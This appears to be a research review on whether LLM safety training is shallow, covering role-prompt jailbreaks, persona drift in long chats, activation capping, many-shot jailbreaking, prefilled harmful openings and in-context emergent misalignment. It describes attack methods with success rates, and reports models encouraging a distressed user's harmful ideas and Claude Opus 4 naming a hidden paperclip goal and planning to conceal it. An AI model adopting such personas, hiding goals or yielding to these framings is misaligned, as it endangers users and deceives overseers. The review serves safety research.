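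Lu and colleagues tested models on 1,100 pairs of a role prompt and a harmful question, taken from a published set of attacks. In one pair, the model is told to play an eco-extremist who promotes violence, and the user asks how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment. Without the role prompt, the models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the questions. With it, they did so in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases. Pushing the models' activations along the axis towards the Assistant made harmful answers much rarer. The models usually still discussed the question, but suggested, for example, a boycott instead of vandalism.

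The role prompts removed most of the default protection in all three models. But the roles in the attack set were chosen to suit the questions. An eco-extremist is more likely than most characters to endorse sabotage, and the role also gives the model a pretext for answering. The jump from under 5% to over 65% is therefore close to the most that a role can achieve, and is weak evidence about the effect of a villain role unrelated to the request.

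In a further experiment, Lu and colleagues had the model take on one of the 275 roles and answer an unrelated question, then gave it a harmful question with no special link to the role. They used 2,750 of these openings and 440 harmful questions. The model's position on the axis after its first answer correlated with the rate of harmful second answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate between openings. Openings that left the model near the Assistant end of the axis very rarely led to harmful answers.

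Much of the remaining variation must come from which character the model moved towards. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. Distance from the Assistant therefore seems to make harmful traits possible but not to determine whether the model takes them on. A measure of safety training based on this distance would count the angel and the demon as equal failures.

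### Drifting away without an attack

A model can also move along the axis during ordinary conversation. Lu and colleagues had frontier models play users in four kinds of dialogue, with 100 dialogues of each kind and up to 15 turns in each, and gave the model under test no system prompt. The tested model stayed close to the Assistant in coding and writing sessions but moved far away when the user worked through emotional problems or pressed it about its own awareness. All three tested models did this, whichever frontier model played the user.

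Some of these conversations ended badly. When a simulated user told Qwen that their family was worried about their theories of AI consciousness, Qwen told the user that they were "touching the edges of something real". Llama gradually presented itself as a distressed user's special companion, and when the user spoke of leaving the world behind, it endorsed the idea and failed to recognise an emergency. Neither user had asked for a harmful character. A test that counts the words needed to make a model play Voldemort would miss this kind of failure, which people in distress are more likely to encounter than a Voldemort persona.

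The model's position on the axis depended mostly on what the user had just written. From the user's latest message alone, Lu and colleagues could predict 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous answer. These results only partly fit the word "drift", which suggests a gradual movement away from the Assistant. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model near the Assistant, whereas intimate disclosures and demands to say what existence feels like drew it away. Long conversations may matter mainly because they lead users to write such messages.

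A model can also move out of a harmful persona during a conversation. In one dialogue, Qwen played a broker who arranges insider trading, and at first it consistently gave unethical advice. The user then asked ordinary questions about how to research investments, and the model moved back towards the Assistant. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated samples. A tester who asks neutral questions between the role prompt and the harmful request could therefore judge the same model safer than a tester who makes the request immediately.

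These results come from simulated users, which may be more persistent or more eloquent than real ones. None of the three models was a frontier model or reasoned at length before answering. Lu and colleagues also think the assumption that one straight direction captures the Assistant is probably wrong in detail.

### Holding a model near the Assistant

If leaving the Assistant's region causes harm, preventing the model from leaving should reduce it. Lu and colleagues tested this with activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis. With $v$ scaled to length one and a threshold $\tau$, the method replaces the activation $h$ at a layer as follows:

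$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0\big).$$

If the activation is above the threshold, the minimum is zero and the activation stays the same. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of $v$ to bring it up to $\tau$. Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ near the typical value for the default Assistant and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

This reduced harmful answers to the role-play attacks by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In the troubling conversations, the capped Qwen stopped encouraging the user's delusions, and the capped Llama recognised the signs of severe distress. But Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold by trying many settings on these same kinds of tests, so the reduction might be somewhat smaller on new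 attacks.

Capping activations adds no training, so the models' safe behaviour must still have been available while they gave harmful answers. The role prompt had moved them out of the region where that behaviour applies. This is the best evidence for Lu and colleagues' conclusion that post-training only loosely tethers a model to the Assistant. The training appears shallow here with respect to prompts, because a role prompt removes its effect and a small correction to the activations restores much of it.

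A 60% reduction from rates between 65.3% and 88.5% would still leave harmful answers to 26–35% of the questions, far above the level without a role prompt. These remaining answers are harder to explain, because the activations at the capped layers were at least as Assistant-like as usual. Either the Assistant goes along with some of the requests when they come with a role, or the models also represent harmful characters along other directions. In the first case, tying the model more firmly to its default persona would not help.

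### Why assigned characters fade

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep an assigned persona over a long conversation. They used system prompts to assign eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the murderous computer HAL 9000, to seven models. They then held conversations of more than 100 rounds. Some were interviews about the character's life, and others were series of everyday tasks, such as planning a trip to Lyon. At ten points in each conversation, they asked the model questions from standard tests, with the conversation so far as context.

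The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, and faster when the user set tasks. The models lost the characters' knowledge and style, and their answers to a personality questionnaire moved towards those of the same model with no character. By the end, the models' responses contained about 41% fewer of the word patterns that distinguish a character from the default. Every conversation fitted well within the amount of text the models can read at once, so they had not run out of memory.

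At the start, models with a character answered more harmful questions than models without one, and also refused more harmless ones. As the characters faded over the conversation, the models refused more harmful questions, approaching the normal rate. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, at first gave an in-character answer to a question about killing someone painfully, but refused outright after 102 rounds. In the interviews, the models also refused more harmless questions over time, so part of the apparent gain in safety there was a general increase in caution.

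This drift towards the Assistant is hard to explain if a model weighs the evidence about who is speaking. In an interview with Lestat, every reply in Lestat's voice adds to the evidence that Lestat is speaking, so the character should become more stable as the conversation goes on. The drift also counts against Nardo's conjecture that conversations move towards the villain, because here even the villains moved towards the Assistant. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that a growing conversation dilutes the description of the character, while the model's trained habits remain as strong as before. The evidence-weighing theory could still explain the drift if the first replies were already slightly out of character, because each lapse would then count as evidence that the Assistant is speaking.

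The results also seem to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, whose models drifted away from the Assistant. Part of the difference comes from what the conversations were about. Everyday tasks drew models towards the Assistant in both studies, while Lu and colleagues saw drift away from it mainly in talk about emotions and consciousness. But the interviews also weakened the characters, which the content of the latest message can't easily explain. The starting points may matter too, as this study began with a character in the system prompt and Lu and colleagues used no system prompt.

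A score based on the first answer would therefore exaggerate the harm a persona can do over a long conversation. It would exaggerate less for more capable models, because larger models kept their characters better, although even the largest lost some. A tester could record how many rounds a model keeps up a harmful character as well as how few words it takes to start it. If two models play Voldemort after one sentence, but one drops him by the tenth round and the other plays him throughout a long conversation, a test that measures only how easily the character is started would give them the same score.

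### The secret paperclip goal

A stock villain can appear even when the prompt names no character. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, in which the Assistant reminded itself not to reveal its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", planned how to hide this, and then gave the user an ordinary, helpful answer.

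Marks and colleagues think the paperclip goal came from writing about AI takeover, where an AI that wants to fill the world with paperclips is a familiar example. On their account, the network represented the Assistant as an AI and, given text saying it had a secret goal, filled in the one such characters usually have. They consider it extremely implausible that training had produced the goal by accident, because nothing in Claude's post-training would reward an interest in paperclips. They add that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world to make paperclips, which suggests that this stock character is easy to bring out before training has refined the Assistant.

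Their explanation of the paperclips is convincing. A goal that arose in training would probably be connected to what training rewards, such as high marks or satisfied users. The opening words also presupposed a secret goal, so the model had to name one or contradict its own sentence. Leading questions had a similar effect in Personascope, where the persona's apparent depth disappeared when the questions no longer suggested the answers.

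But the example gives almost no evidence about whether the model had some other hidden goal. A model might write "paperclips" with or without one, because that is the most likely end to the sentence. The helpful answer that followed does not help distinguish the two cases, since a model hiding a goal would also give a helpful answer. Better evidence would come from situations that do not mention hidden goals, but where a model with one would choose differently.

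Under the proposed measure, Claude Opus 4's safety training would look shallow, because about a dozen words brought out a scheming AI persona. But those words may have drawn only on the model's knowledge of a cliché, which safety training has little reason to erase. The cliché may still influence conduct if a model learns from it how AIs behave. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that more descriptions of badly behaved AIs in the pre-training text led to a worse-behaved assistant. That would be a reason to care about the cliché, but the persona's appearance after a leading opening does not measure how much the cliché influences the model at other times.

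### Role-play and long conversations in frontier models

Developers run related tests on much more capable models, though they seldom report them as measures of personas. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes conversations in which another model plays a user who gradually tries to lead Claude towards harm. Anthropic ran these conversations with and without its chat service's system prompt, and left out the filters and monitoring it uses in production. Claude behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of the conversations about suicide and self-harm without the system prompt, and in 94% with it. For child safety, the figures were 84% and 100%.

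Context that pushes towards good behaviour therefore matters a great deal for this model. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, Llama 2's default system prompt delayed bad behaviour by only about one sentence. The two results are not directly comparable, and the 60% figure has a margin of error of 14 points either way. But they show why anyone reporting a persona score should state which system prompt the model had, since safety training in the same weights could look shallow in one product and deep in another.

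For role-play, Anthropic reports expert reviewers' impressions but no figures. The reviewers found Claude slightly more willing than its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5, to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. Anthropic had noted a similar weakness to fictional framings in Claude Opus 5. In both cases, the user needed only an acceptable reason for wanting the character, not an elaborate attack. The reviewers also observed that the newer model still declined to give the most dangerous practical steps, even when it had gone further than it should in the discussion.

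The reviewers saw two recurring problems in long conversations. Claude sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and it sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. The second problem is surprising under the mixture theory, in which each refusal is evidence that a well-behaved persona is speaking. The user's later messages may have outweighed the refusals, or the model may be open to renegotiating a limit when new reasons appear. Anthropic says the problems are not pervasive, and its chat system prompt partly corrects them.

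OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra withstands attempts to bypass its safety training significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, including over longer interactions, and credits new training techniques. This suggests that language models need not be as easy to overcome with role prompts as the three older open models were in Lu and colleagues' tests. The new training may have weakened harmful characters, strengthened the Assistant or taught the model to recognise attacks. Any of these would make attacks fail more often, so the improvement alone doesn't show which occurred.

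Anthropic also runs a broader audit, in which a model investigates Claude in about 4,100 sessions, and acknowledges gaps in it. The audit has limited coverage of very long interactions, although a user may need many turns to talk a model into misbehaving. It also uses attacks mainly to see whether Claude will help with misuse, and does not look for subtler changes in Claude's behaviour afterwards. It would therefore not detect whether Claude, after agreeing to speak as an extremist, acted differently in unrelated work.

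## How behaviour changes as harmful examples are added to the prompt

A tester can add examples of bad behaviour to a prompt one at a time and plot how the model responds, whereas a role prompt gives only one result for each wording. In many-shot prompting, the tester fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant behaves badly, then asks a new question. The plot shows how the model behaves with no examples, how quickly its behaviour changes as examples are added, and where the change levels off. Safety training could affect any of these, and a single count of the examples needed to bring out bad behaviour would not show which.

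### Hundreds of invented exchanges

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, all since replaced, including Claude 2.0 and GPT-4, by adding harmful examples to their prompts. The researchers had a model without harmlessness training write hundreds of harmful questions and compliant answers. They shuffled these, laid them out as a conversation with the model under test, and ended with the question they wanted answered. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 consistently led it to give harmful responses, including insults to the user and violent or deceitful content.

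The tests of malevolent personality come closest to measuring a persona. They consist of yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy, for example whether the model would do whatever it takes to get what it wants. About 128 examples were enough for all five models to adopt the harmful answers, although a one-word answer is weak evidence of how a model would behave.

Varied examples could draw a harmful answer even when none matched the subject of the final question. When the question asked for help with deception, examples about discrimination alone did not draw a harmful answer, but a mix from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. This is expected if the model was inferring a character, because bad answers on many subjects suggest a speaker who is bad in general, whereas a narrow rule could account for bad answers on one subject. A broad rule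 to comply with every request would also explain the result.

### Intercept and exponent

Anil and colleagues also recorded the probability that a model gave to a particular harmful answer, which can rise a long way before the model ever writes such an answer. They found that its average negative logarithm, which falls as the answer becomes more likely, followed a power law in the number of examples $n$:

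$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful answer})] = C n^{-\alpha} + F.$$

Here $C$ sets the starting level, the exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the examples take effect, and $F$ is a floor that remains however many examples the prompt contains. If $F$ is zero, the curve becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The line's intercept depends on $C$, and its steepness is $\alpha$.

The two quantities affect safety very differently. When $F$ is zero, it takes $(C/\ell)^{1/\alpha}$ examples to bring the left-hand side down to $\ell$. If $\alpha$ were one half, doubling $C$ would quadruple the number of examples needed. That may be enough to protect a model that can read only short prompts, but a long enough prompt would still succeed. Further examples would be useless only if the exponent $\alpha$ were near zero or the floor $F$ were high.

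Anil and colleagues tracked how the curve changed during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both made the harmful answer less likely at the start of the curve, which raised the intercept, but neither reduced the exponent. The researchers then trained the model against the attack on prompts that contained up to ten harmful examples followed by a good reply. When they tested it with up to 30 examples, again only the intercept had clearly changed. On this evidence, safety training was shallow with respect to prompts because it only increased the number of examples needed to bring back the harmful behaviour.

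The exponent also reflects abilities that have little to do with safety. Models learned from examples on tests of logic and trivia according to similar power laws. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents and needed fewer harmful examples. A large model could therefore look more shallowly trained than a small one just because it learns better from its prompt. To separate this ability from the effects of safety training, a tester would need to measure how quickly each model picks up harmless behaviour from examples, much as Personascope used Curie as a harmless control for role-play.

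A short warning can make a prompt with hundreds of harmful examples much less effective. On requests about deception, a prompt with 205 such examples drew harmful answers 61% of the time. Opening the prompt with examples of refusals reduced this to 54%, but adding warnings about jailbreaks before and after it reduced it to 2%. If the model only uses the prompt as evidence about who is speaking, that can explain why a few refusals barely matter against 205 harmful answers. The warning's effect is harder to explain this way, and the model may have treated the warning as an instruction.

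### A Bayesian account of the curve

A power law describes the curve without explaining it. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives a curve by assuming that the model uses examples to work out which task it is doing. A task can be anything from classifying film reviews to answering as a psychopath, so the theory covers personas as a special case.

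The derivation starts with a model that knows $M$ tasks and gives task $m$ a prior weight $\rho_m$ before it reads anything. Let $p_m$ be the probability that task $m$ gives to an example of the behaviour in the prompt. Each example multiplies the weight of every task by that task's $p_m$, so after $n$ examples the weight of task $m$ is proportional to $\rho_m p_m^{\,n}$. The probability of the next example is then the average of the $p_m$ under these new weights:

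$$P(\text{next example}) = \frac{\sum_m \rho_m\, p_m^{\,n+1}}{\sum_m \rho_m\, p_m^{\,n}}.$$

This treats every example as one equal piece of evidence. Real examples contain many tokens and differ in how much evidence they provide, so Arora and colleagues multiply $n$ by an efficiency $K$ estimated from the data (if $K = 2$, each example counts as two).

They also reduce the number of unknowns by using one probability, $P^+$, for examples under the task that produced them, and another, $P^-$, for the same examples under other tasks. With $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ as the matching prior weights, the odds in favour of the demonstrated task after $n$ examples are

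$$\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-}\left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{Kn}.$$

Suppose each harmful example in the prompt doubles the odds of the harmful persona. A persona with a prior weight of 1% starts at odds of 1 to 99 and reaches even odds after about 6.6 examples. If safety training cuts the prior weight to 0.01%, the odds start at 1 to 9,999 and it takes about 13.3 examples to reach even odds, so making the persona a hundred times less likely adds fewer than seven examples.

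The formula also predicts that the curve levels off at $P^+$, whatever the prior weight was. Training that only lowers the prior weight delays the rise but does not change this final level. Training that damages the model's knowledge of how the persona answers should lower the final level, because the model would then reproduce those answers poorly even with all the weight on the persona. The final level may therefore be a better measure of whether training has removed the persona than the number of examples needed to reach it.

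### Toy models with a known prior

Nobody knows the true prior weight of a psychopathic persona in a commercial model, so Arora and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on strings of symbols from five random processes. Each process produced a fifth of the data, so the correct prior weights were equal. The fitted weights were noisy but roughly equal, which gives some reason to trust the formula's estimates.

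The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on strings from only one of the five processes, as a toy version of safety training that favours one persona over the others. Light fine-tuning mostly changed the prior weight given to each process. After a certain amount of fine-tuning, almost all the weight moved abruptly to the favoured process, and larger networks needed more training to reach this point. Heavier fine-tuning also lowered the probabilities that the networks gave to typical strings from the other four processes, which suggests that the networks were losing the knowledge needed to imitate those processes.

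Besides changing the prior weights, direct preference optimisation (DPO) made the networks worse at modelling all five processes, including the favoured one. This may be related to Moskvoretskii and colleagues' finding that steering OLMo-3-7B along the evil direction lost effect mainly during preference optimisation. The Bayesian formula and the three alternatives to it all fitted worse as DPO went on, so the inferred prior weights are less reliable for a kind of training that developers use heavily.

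### Llama before and after post-training

Arora and colleagues next compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning tests, three personality tests and a set of harmful requests with compliant answers. The tuned version had lower fitted prior weights for all the unsafe behaviours. With enough examples, though, both versions gave the demonstrated task a probability close to 1, and the unsafe behaviour returned. The researchers concluded that post-training had changed how likely the model was to begin such a task but not its knowledge of the task. They suggest this may be because post-training uses so much less computation than pre-training.

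Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes each sentence of bad text stronger evidence for a bad persona. If this were true in general, safety training should have made harmful examples work faster, but neither Anil's group nor Arora's found that it did. The studies define the speed of learning differently and test different models, so these results do not refute the conjecture. However, they make the change of prompt format a more likely cause of the fivefold difference that Wolf and colleagues measured between the base and chat versions of Llama 2.

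The meaning of the prior weight depends on the formula that produces it. On seven Gemma and Llama models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian formula had an average error of 0.163, compared with 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.168 for a power law. Most of the differences between formulas were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners. A researcher could instead describe the same Llama curves with a power law, without referring to a suppressed persona.

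In the toy models, the Bayesian formula predicted best from little data. When the researchers fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve, the Bayesian formula's error on the remaining 95% was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law. That could help a tester who can run only short prompts to predict the effect of longer ones.

### When later examples count for less

The example in which every piece of evidence doubles the odds is too simple, because later examples tend to add less than earlier ones. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, built this into a formula for the log odds of a persona after $n$ examples:

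$$\log(\text{odds}) = b + \gamma\, n^{1-d} + a\,m.$$

The term $b$ is the log of the prior odds, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $d$ sets how quickly further examples lose value. The last term is the effect of steering the model with a persona vector of strength $m$.

If, for illustration, $d = 0.5$ and the first example still doubles the odds, the persona with a prior weight of 1% needs 44 examples to reach even odds instead of 6.6, and the one with a prior weight of 0.01% needs 177 instead of 13.3. Cutting the prior weight a hundredfold now quadruples the number of examples needed instead of doubling it. A tester who does not know $d$ cannot infer the prior weight from the number of examples.

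Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with three harmful personas (psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic) and two nihilistic ones, using up to 128 examples and 33 steering strengths. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. The formula also predicted how many examples would make the persona the more likely one. Steering shifted this number as a change in prior weight would, though very strong steering made the answers random.

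These results connect two ways safety training can be shallow. If steering and examples both add to the same log odds, a persona that takes little steering to bring out will also take few examples. High scores on both tests would then not be fully independent evidence of shallow training.

Narcissism needed more examples than the other personas, and steering affected it less. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the narcissism examples may give a weaker signal of the persona. If so, narcissism has low distinguishability, which a tester could mistake for thorough suppression.

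### Flattening the curve

Some kinds of fine-tuning do change the exponent, although Anil and colleagues found that theirs did not. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples, which included long runs of harmful exchanges ending in a proper reply, ordinary conversations and number puzzles. Half of the harmful runs used imitation user and assistant labels instead of the model's real ones, because an attacker would need imitations if the company running the model removed the real labels from users' text.

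Fine-tuning changed the slope of the curve for prompts full of insults from −0.013 to 0.001, so further examples no longer made insults more likely. After 48 examples, judge models rated 97% to 100% of the fine-tuned model's replies as appropriate, compared with 3% to 4% of the original model's. The fine-tuned model still learned a harmless task from examples as well as the original did, so it had kept its general ability to continue patterns.

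Fine-tuning did not flatten the curve for every set of harmful requests. On one set, the slope was still −0.011, and Ackerman and Panickssery projected that harmful answers would begin to appear at around 256 examples, about four times as much text as they could fit in a prompt.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from Anil and colleagues' result to the imitation labels in their own training data. The length of the training prompts may matter as well. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts with at most 10 examples and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 insults or 49 harmful answers and tested on no more than 48. Their model may have learned to resist prompts of the lengths it had seen, and only tests with hundreds of examples could show whether the resistance extends further.

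Even a completely flat curve would not show that the persona had gone. The training taught the model to stop continuing a long run of harmful answers, which it can do by recognising the attack. A different kind of prompt, such as a system prompt that names a villain, might still bring out the same persona. Many-shot prompts are therefore a poor test of whether the persona remains in a model that has trained on them.

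### Eight bad examples and broad misalignment

Examples of bad advice on one narrow subject can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment when it results from fine-tuning. Afonin and colleagues (2026) reported that examples in the prompt can cause it without changing the model's weights, and explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) then asked which feature of the prompt causes this.

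In one experiment, models received eight pieces of risky financial advice or reckless advice on extreme sports, followed by one of 64 questions on other topics. The advice appeared either as the assistant's answers to earlier questions or, in the same words, as documents to consult. With the financial advice, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 30.6% of the time when the advice appeared as the assistant's answers and 0.6% when it appeared as documents. With the sports advice, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%. When a user described feeling isolated after moving abroad, Gemini recommended cutting off their social support if the advice had appeared as the assistant's answers, but suggested learning the language and building a community gradually if it had appeared as documents.

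Other models reacted much less, or showed no difference between demonstrations and documents:

| Model | Increase in misaligned answers from demonstrations over documents |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.0 points (finance), 31.6 (sports), 16.4 (false beliefs) |
| Grok 4.1 | 10.9 points (finance), 12.5 (false beliefs) |
| Kimi K2.5 | a weaker effect, from false beliefs |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.5 | none |

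The effect remained in Gemini after Liu and colleagues removed every question about money, physical risk, health or crime. It almost disappeared when they kept the question-and-answer layout but presented the exchanges as negative examples or as cases involving other people. When they presented the advice as documents and asked Gemini to continue its style, attitude and decision rule, the rate of misaligned answers on the full set of questions rose from zero to 68%. The same request with safe advice produced no misaligned answers.

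Harmful text therefore did little to Gemini unless the prompt also contained a cue to continue in the same way. A persona theory can explain this, because the assistant's earlier answers are much better evidence of its character than a document quoted by a user. But Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction following predicts the same results, since a model that obeys a request to continue harmful advice will produce more of it. They also found that a system message marking the material as untrusted evidence reduced the rate from 40–56% to zero. Such a large change from one message seems easier to explain by how Gemini ranks instructions than by how well training removed a reckless persona.

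Adding examples did not always increase harmful behaviour. On Gemini, the bad financial advice had the strongest effect with two to eight examples. The effect weakened in longer prompts as the model refused more often, possibly because a long run of bad advice is easier to recognise as an attack. Both the power law and the Bayesian formulas predict a steady rise instead. A test that started with 128 examples could therefore miss a failure that needs only four.

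In Liu's tests, open-weight, instruction-tuned Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent. But in Bigelow and colleagues' tests, a small Qwen model adopted harmful personas within 128 examples. The studies used different examples, and Liu's questions were deliberately unrelated to the examples in the prompt. The answer format may also matter, since agreeing with a psychopathic statement takes one word, while giving reckless advice on a new subject takes several sentences, and the model could stop at any point.

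Examples can also bring out a harmful persona less strongly than a direct request does. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) scored how evil four open models' answers were on a scale from 0 to 100. The average score was 17.5 with eight evil examples, 49.9 with a system prompt telling the model to be evil, and 27.7 after fine-tuning on insecure code. This agrees with Personascope, where 32 examples changed GPT-4.1's values less than a two-sentence system prompt did. A persona could therefore seem well suppressed in a test that uses examples but poorly suppressed in one that uses a name or an instruction.

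Li, Dai and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned models were most evil on questions whose activations in the base model were similar to those of the fine-tuning data. Neither kind of prompting consistently produced this pattern. The researchers conclude that this kind of fine-tuning does not give a model a general evil persona. The evidence supports that conclusion, but the comparison is less informative about prompting, because the prompted models had never seen the insecure code that the researchers used to measure similarity.

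### A stored persona or a pattern learned on the spot

A rising curve shows that a model can behave like the examples, but not whether the examples selected a persona that was already there or taught the model a new pattern. The proposed measure depends on this difference, since a pattern that the prompt created is hardly a failure of safety training. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) draws a similar distinction between recognising a task and learning one. A model might recognise the task from pre-training when it sees film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative", and classify new reviews without using the pairings in the prompt. To force a model to learn the pairings, the researchers replaced the labels with meaningless symbols, assigned at random for each prompt.

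Bigelow and colleagues ran something close to this control. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sentences from financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" switched around, so the model had to learn an arbitrary code. It needed substantially more examples to learn the code than to adopt the harmful personas, which is some evidence that the personas already existed in the model. But the code may have been harder to learn just because it had three possible answers, compared with two for the personality questions, and because the model had to override the ordinary meanings of the labels.

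Another weakness of the personality tests is that a model could succeed by giving the opposite of its usual answers, without adopting a psychopathic persona. It can't succeed by always agreeing, because half of the persona's answers are "yes" and half are "no". But a capable model might learn to reverse its answers from a few dozen examples, and the resulting curve would look just like one from a persona.

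A better control would keep the statements and the yes/no format and change only what connects the answers. One set of examples would match the harmful persona, another would match an equally unusual but harmless character, and a third would mix opinions that no recognisable person holds together. If the model needed far fewer examples to adopt the harmful persona than to follow the incoherent mixture, it would probably be drawing on something it had already learned. Comparing the harmful persona with the harmless character would show how much of the speed comes from a general readiness to take on any character. Running all three sets on the base model as well would show whether safety training had made the model slower to adopt the harmful persona in particular or any new character.

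Testers could also look for traits that the examples never showed. Suppose the examples express Voldemort's opinions without his name or history, and the model then answers an open question about its childhood with details from Voldemort's. The examples could not have taught it those details. Gemini's reckless advice about loneliness is weaker evidence, because a model could extend a rule such as "recommend the risky option" from finance to friendship without having stored a reckless character.

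## What first-token changes and refusal directions show about depth

It is hard to tell from prompts alone whether a model stored a persona or built it on the spot, so researchers have also studied what safety training changes inside a model. They found that much of its effect falls on the first few words of an answer, and that refusal depends heavily on a small part of the model's activations. Both findings are now standard evidence that safety training is shallow. But they concern how a model refuses, and drawing conclusions from them about which characters it will play requires a further argument.

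### The first few words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call safety training shallow when it changes mainly the first few tokens of a model's output. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer, and compared the safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base versions at each position $k$ of the answer. Their measure was the KL divergence between the two models' predictions of the next token:

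$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{trained}}(\cdot\mid x, y_{<k})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer up to that position, and $\pi$ stands for a model's probabilities. A value near zero means the two models would continue in almost the same way. The divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later, so the training had much less effect once a harmful answer had begun.

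The trained models also refused in similar words almost every time. Llama 2 chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues supplied such openings to the Llama base model, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 16.4% after "I cannot", and to 2.1% after "I apologize, but I cannot". A few words can bring out a cautious persona in a model without safety training, as well as a harmful persona in a model with it. These results are little evidence of how cautious the base model is by default.

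The trained model, Llama 2 chat, almost never complied with harmful requests on its own, but it complied 42.1% of the time when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer. Random sampling can have a similar effect if the model occasionally doesn't start with its usual refusal. That may be why Llama 2 gave harmful answers to half of Nguyen and colleagues' requests after a hundred tries each.

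Qi and colleagues trace the weakness to the training examples. People who write example answers for a model don't start explaining how to commit a burglary and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what would follow one.

The divergence between the base and trained models' predictions would also start high and then fall if training had only lowered a harmful persona's prior weight. In Wolf and colleagues' mixture, enough harmful tokens would make the ill-behaved part dominate in both models, so their predictions would converge. This pattern therefore can't show whether training taught the model a new opening or made a harmful speaker less likely.

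Some of the training's effect may also reach past the opening. The success rate hardly rose between 20 supplied tokens (56.1%) and 40 (57.0%), so in more than four in ten cases the model still recovered or wrote something the judge considered harmless. However, even the base model, with no opening supplied, gave harmful answers to only 68.6% of the requests.

### Training a model to recover from a harmful start

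To extend the effect of training further into the answer, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 chat on 256 harmful requests. In half of the cases the refusal came at once, and in the rest it followed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's own earlier answers, so that it would stay useful. The attack success rates fell sharply:

| Attack | Before | After |
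|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Many samples with varied settings | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model's scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding barely changed. Shallowness in this sense therefore comes from the choice of training examples and isn't a fixed property of language models. But every attack in the table works by changing how the answer opens, so the results don't show whether the training would stop a villain who begins politely and gives bad advice in the third paragraph. The deeper training made the model more resistant to these attacks, but fine-tuning on harmful examples still undid it.

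The new resistance also had a limited range. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested models with this kind of training on much longer harmful openings. After 500 tokens of harmful text, the models refused only about 40% of the time. As with Ackerman and Panickssery's defence against many-shot prompts, the models may have learned to resist attacks of a familiar length without becoming less willing to continue in a harmful voice.

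### Recognising harm deep into an answer

A model that continues a harmful answer may still recognise that the answer is harmful. In a chat format, each assistant turn begins with a marker. Zhang and colleagues inserted this marker into the middle of harmful answers, as if a new turn were starting, and many models stopped and refused. Without the marker, Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of a harmful answer. With it, the model refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens.

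The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, to distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones. The probe was right more than 99.5% of the time at the inserted marker, far more often than at the last token of the answer. They trained it on answers of up to 500 tokens, but it still caught nearly every harmful answer at 2,500 tokens.

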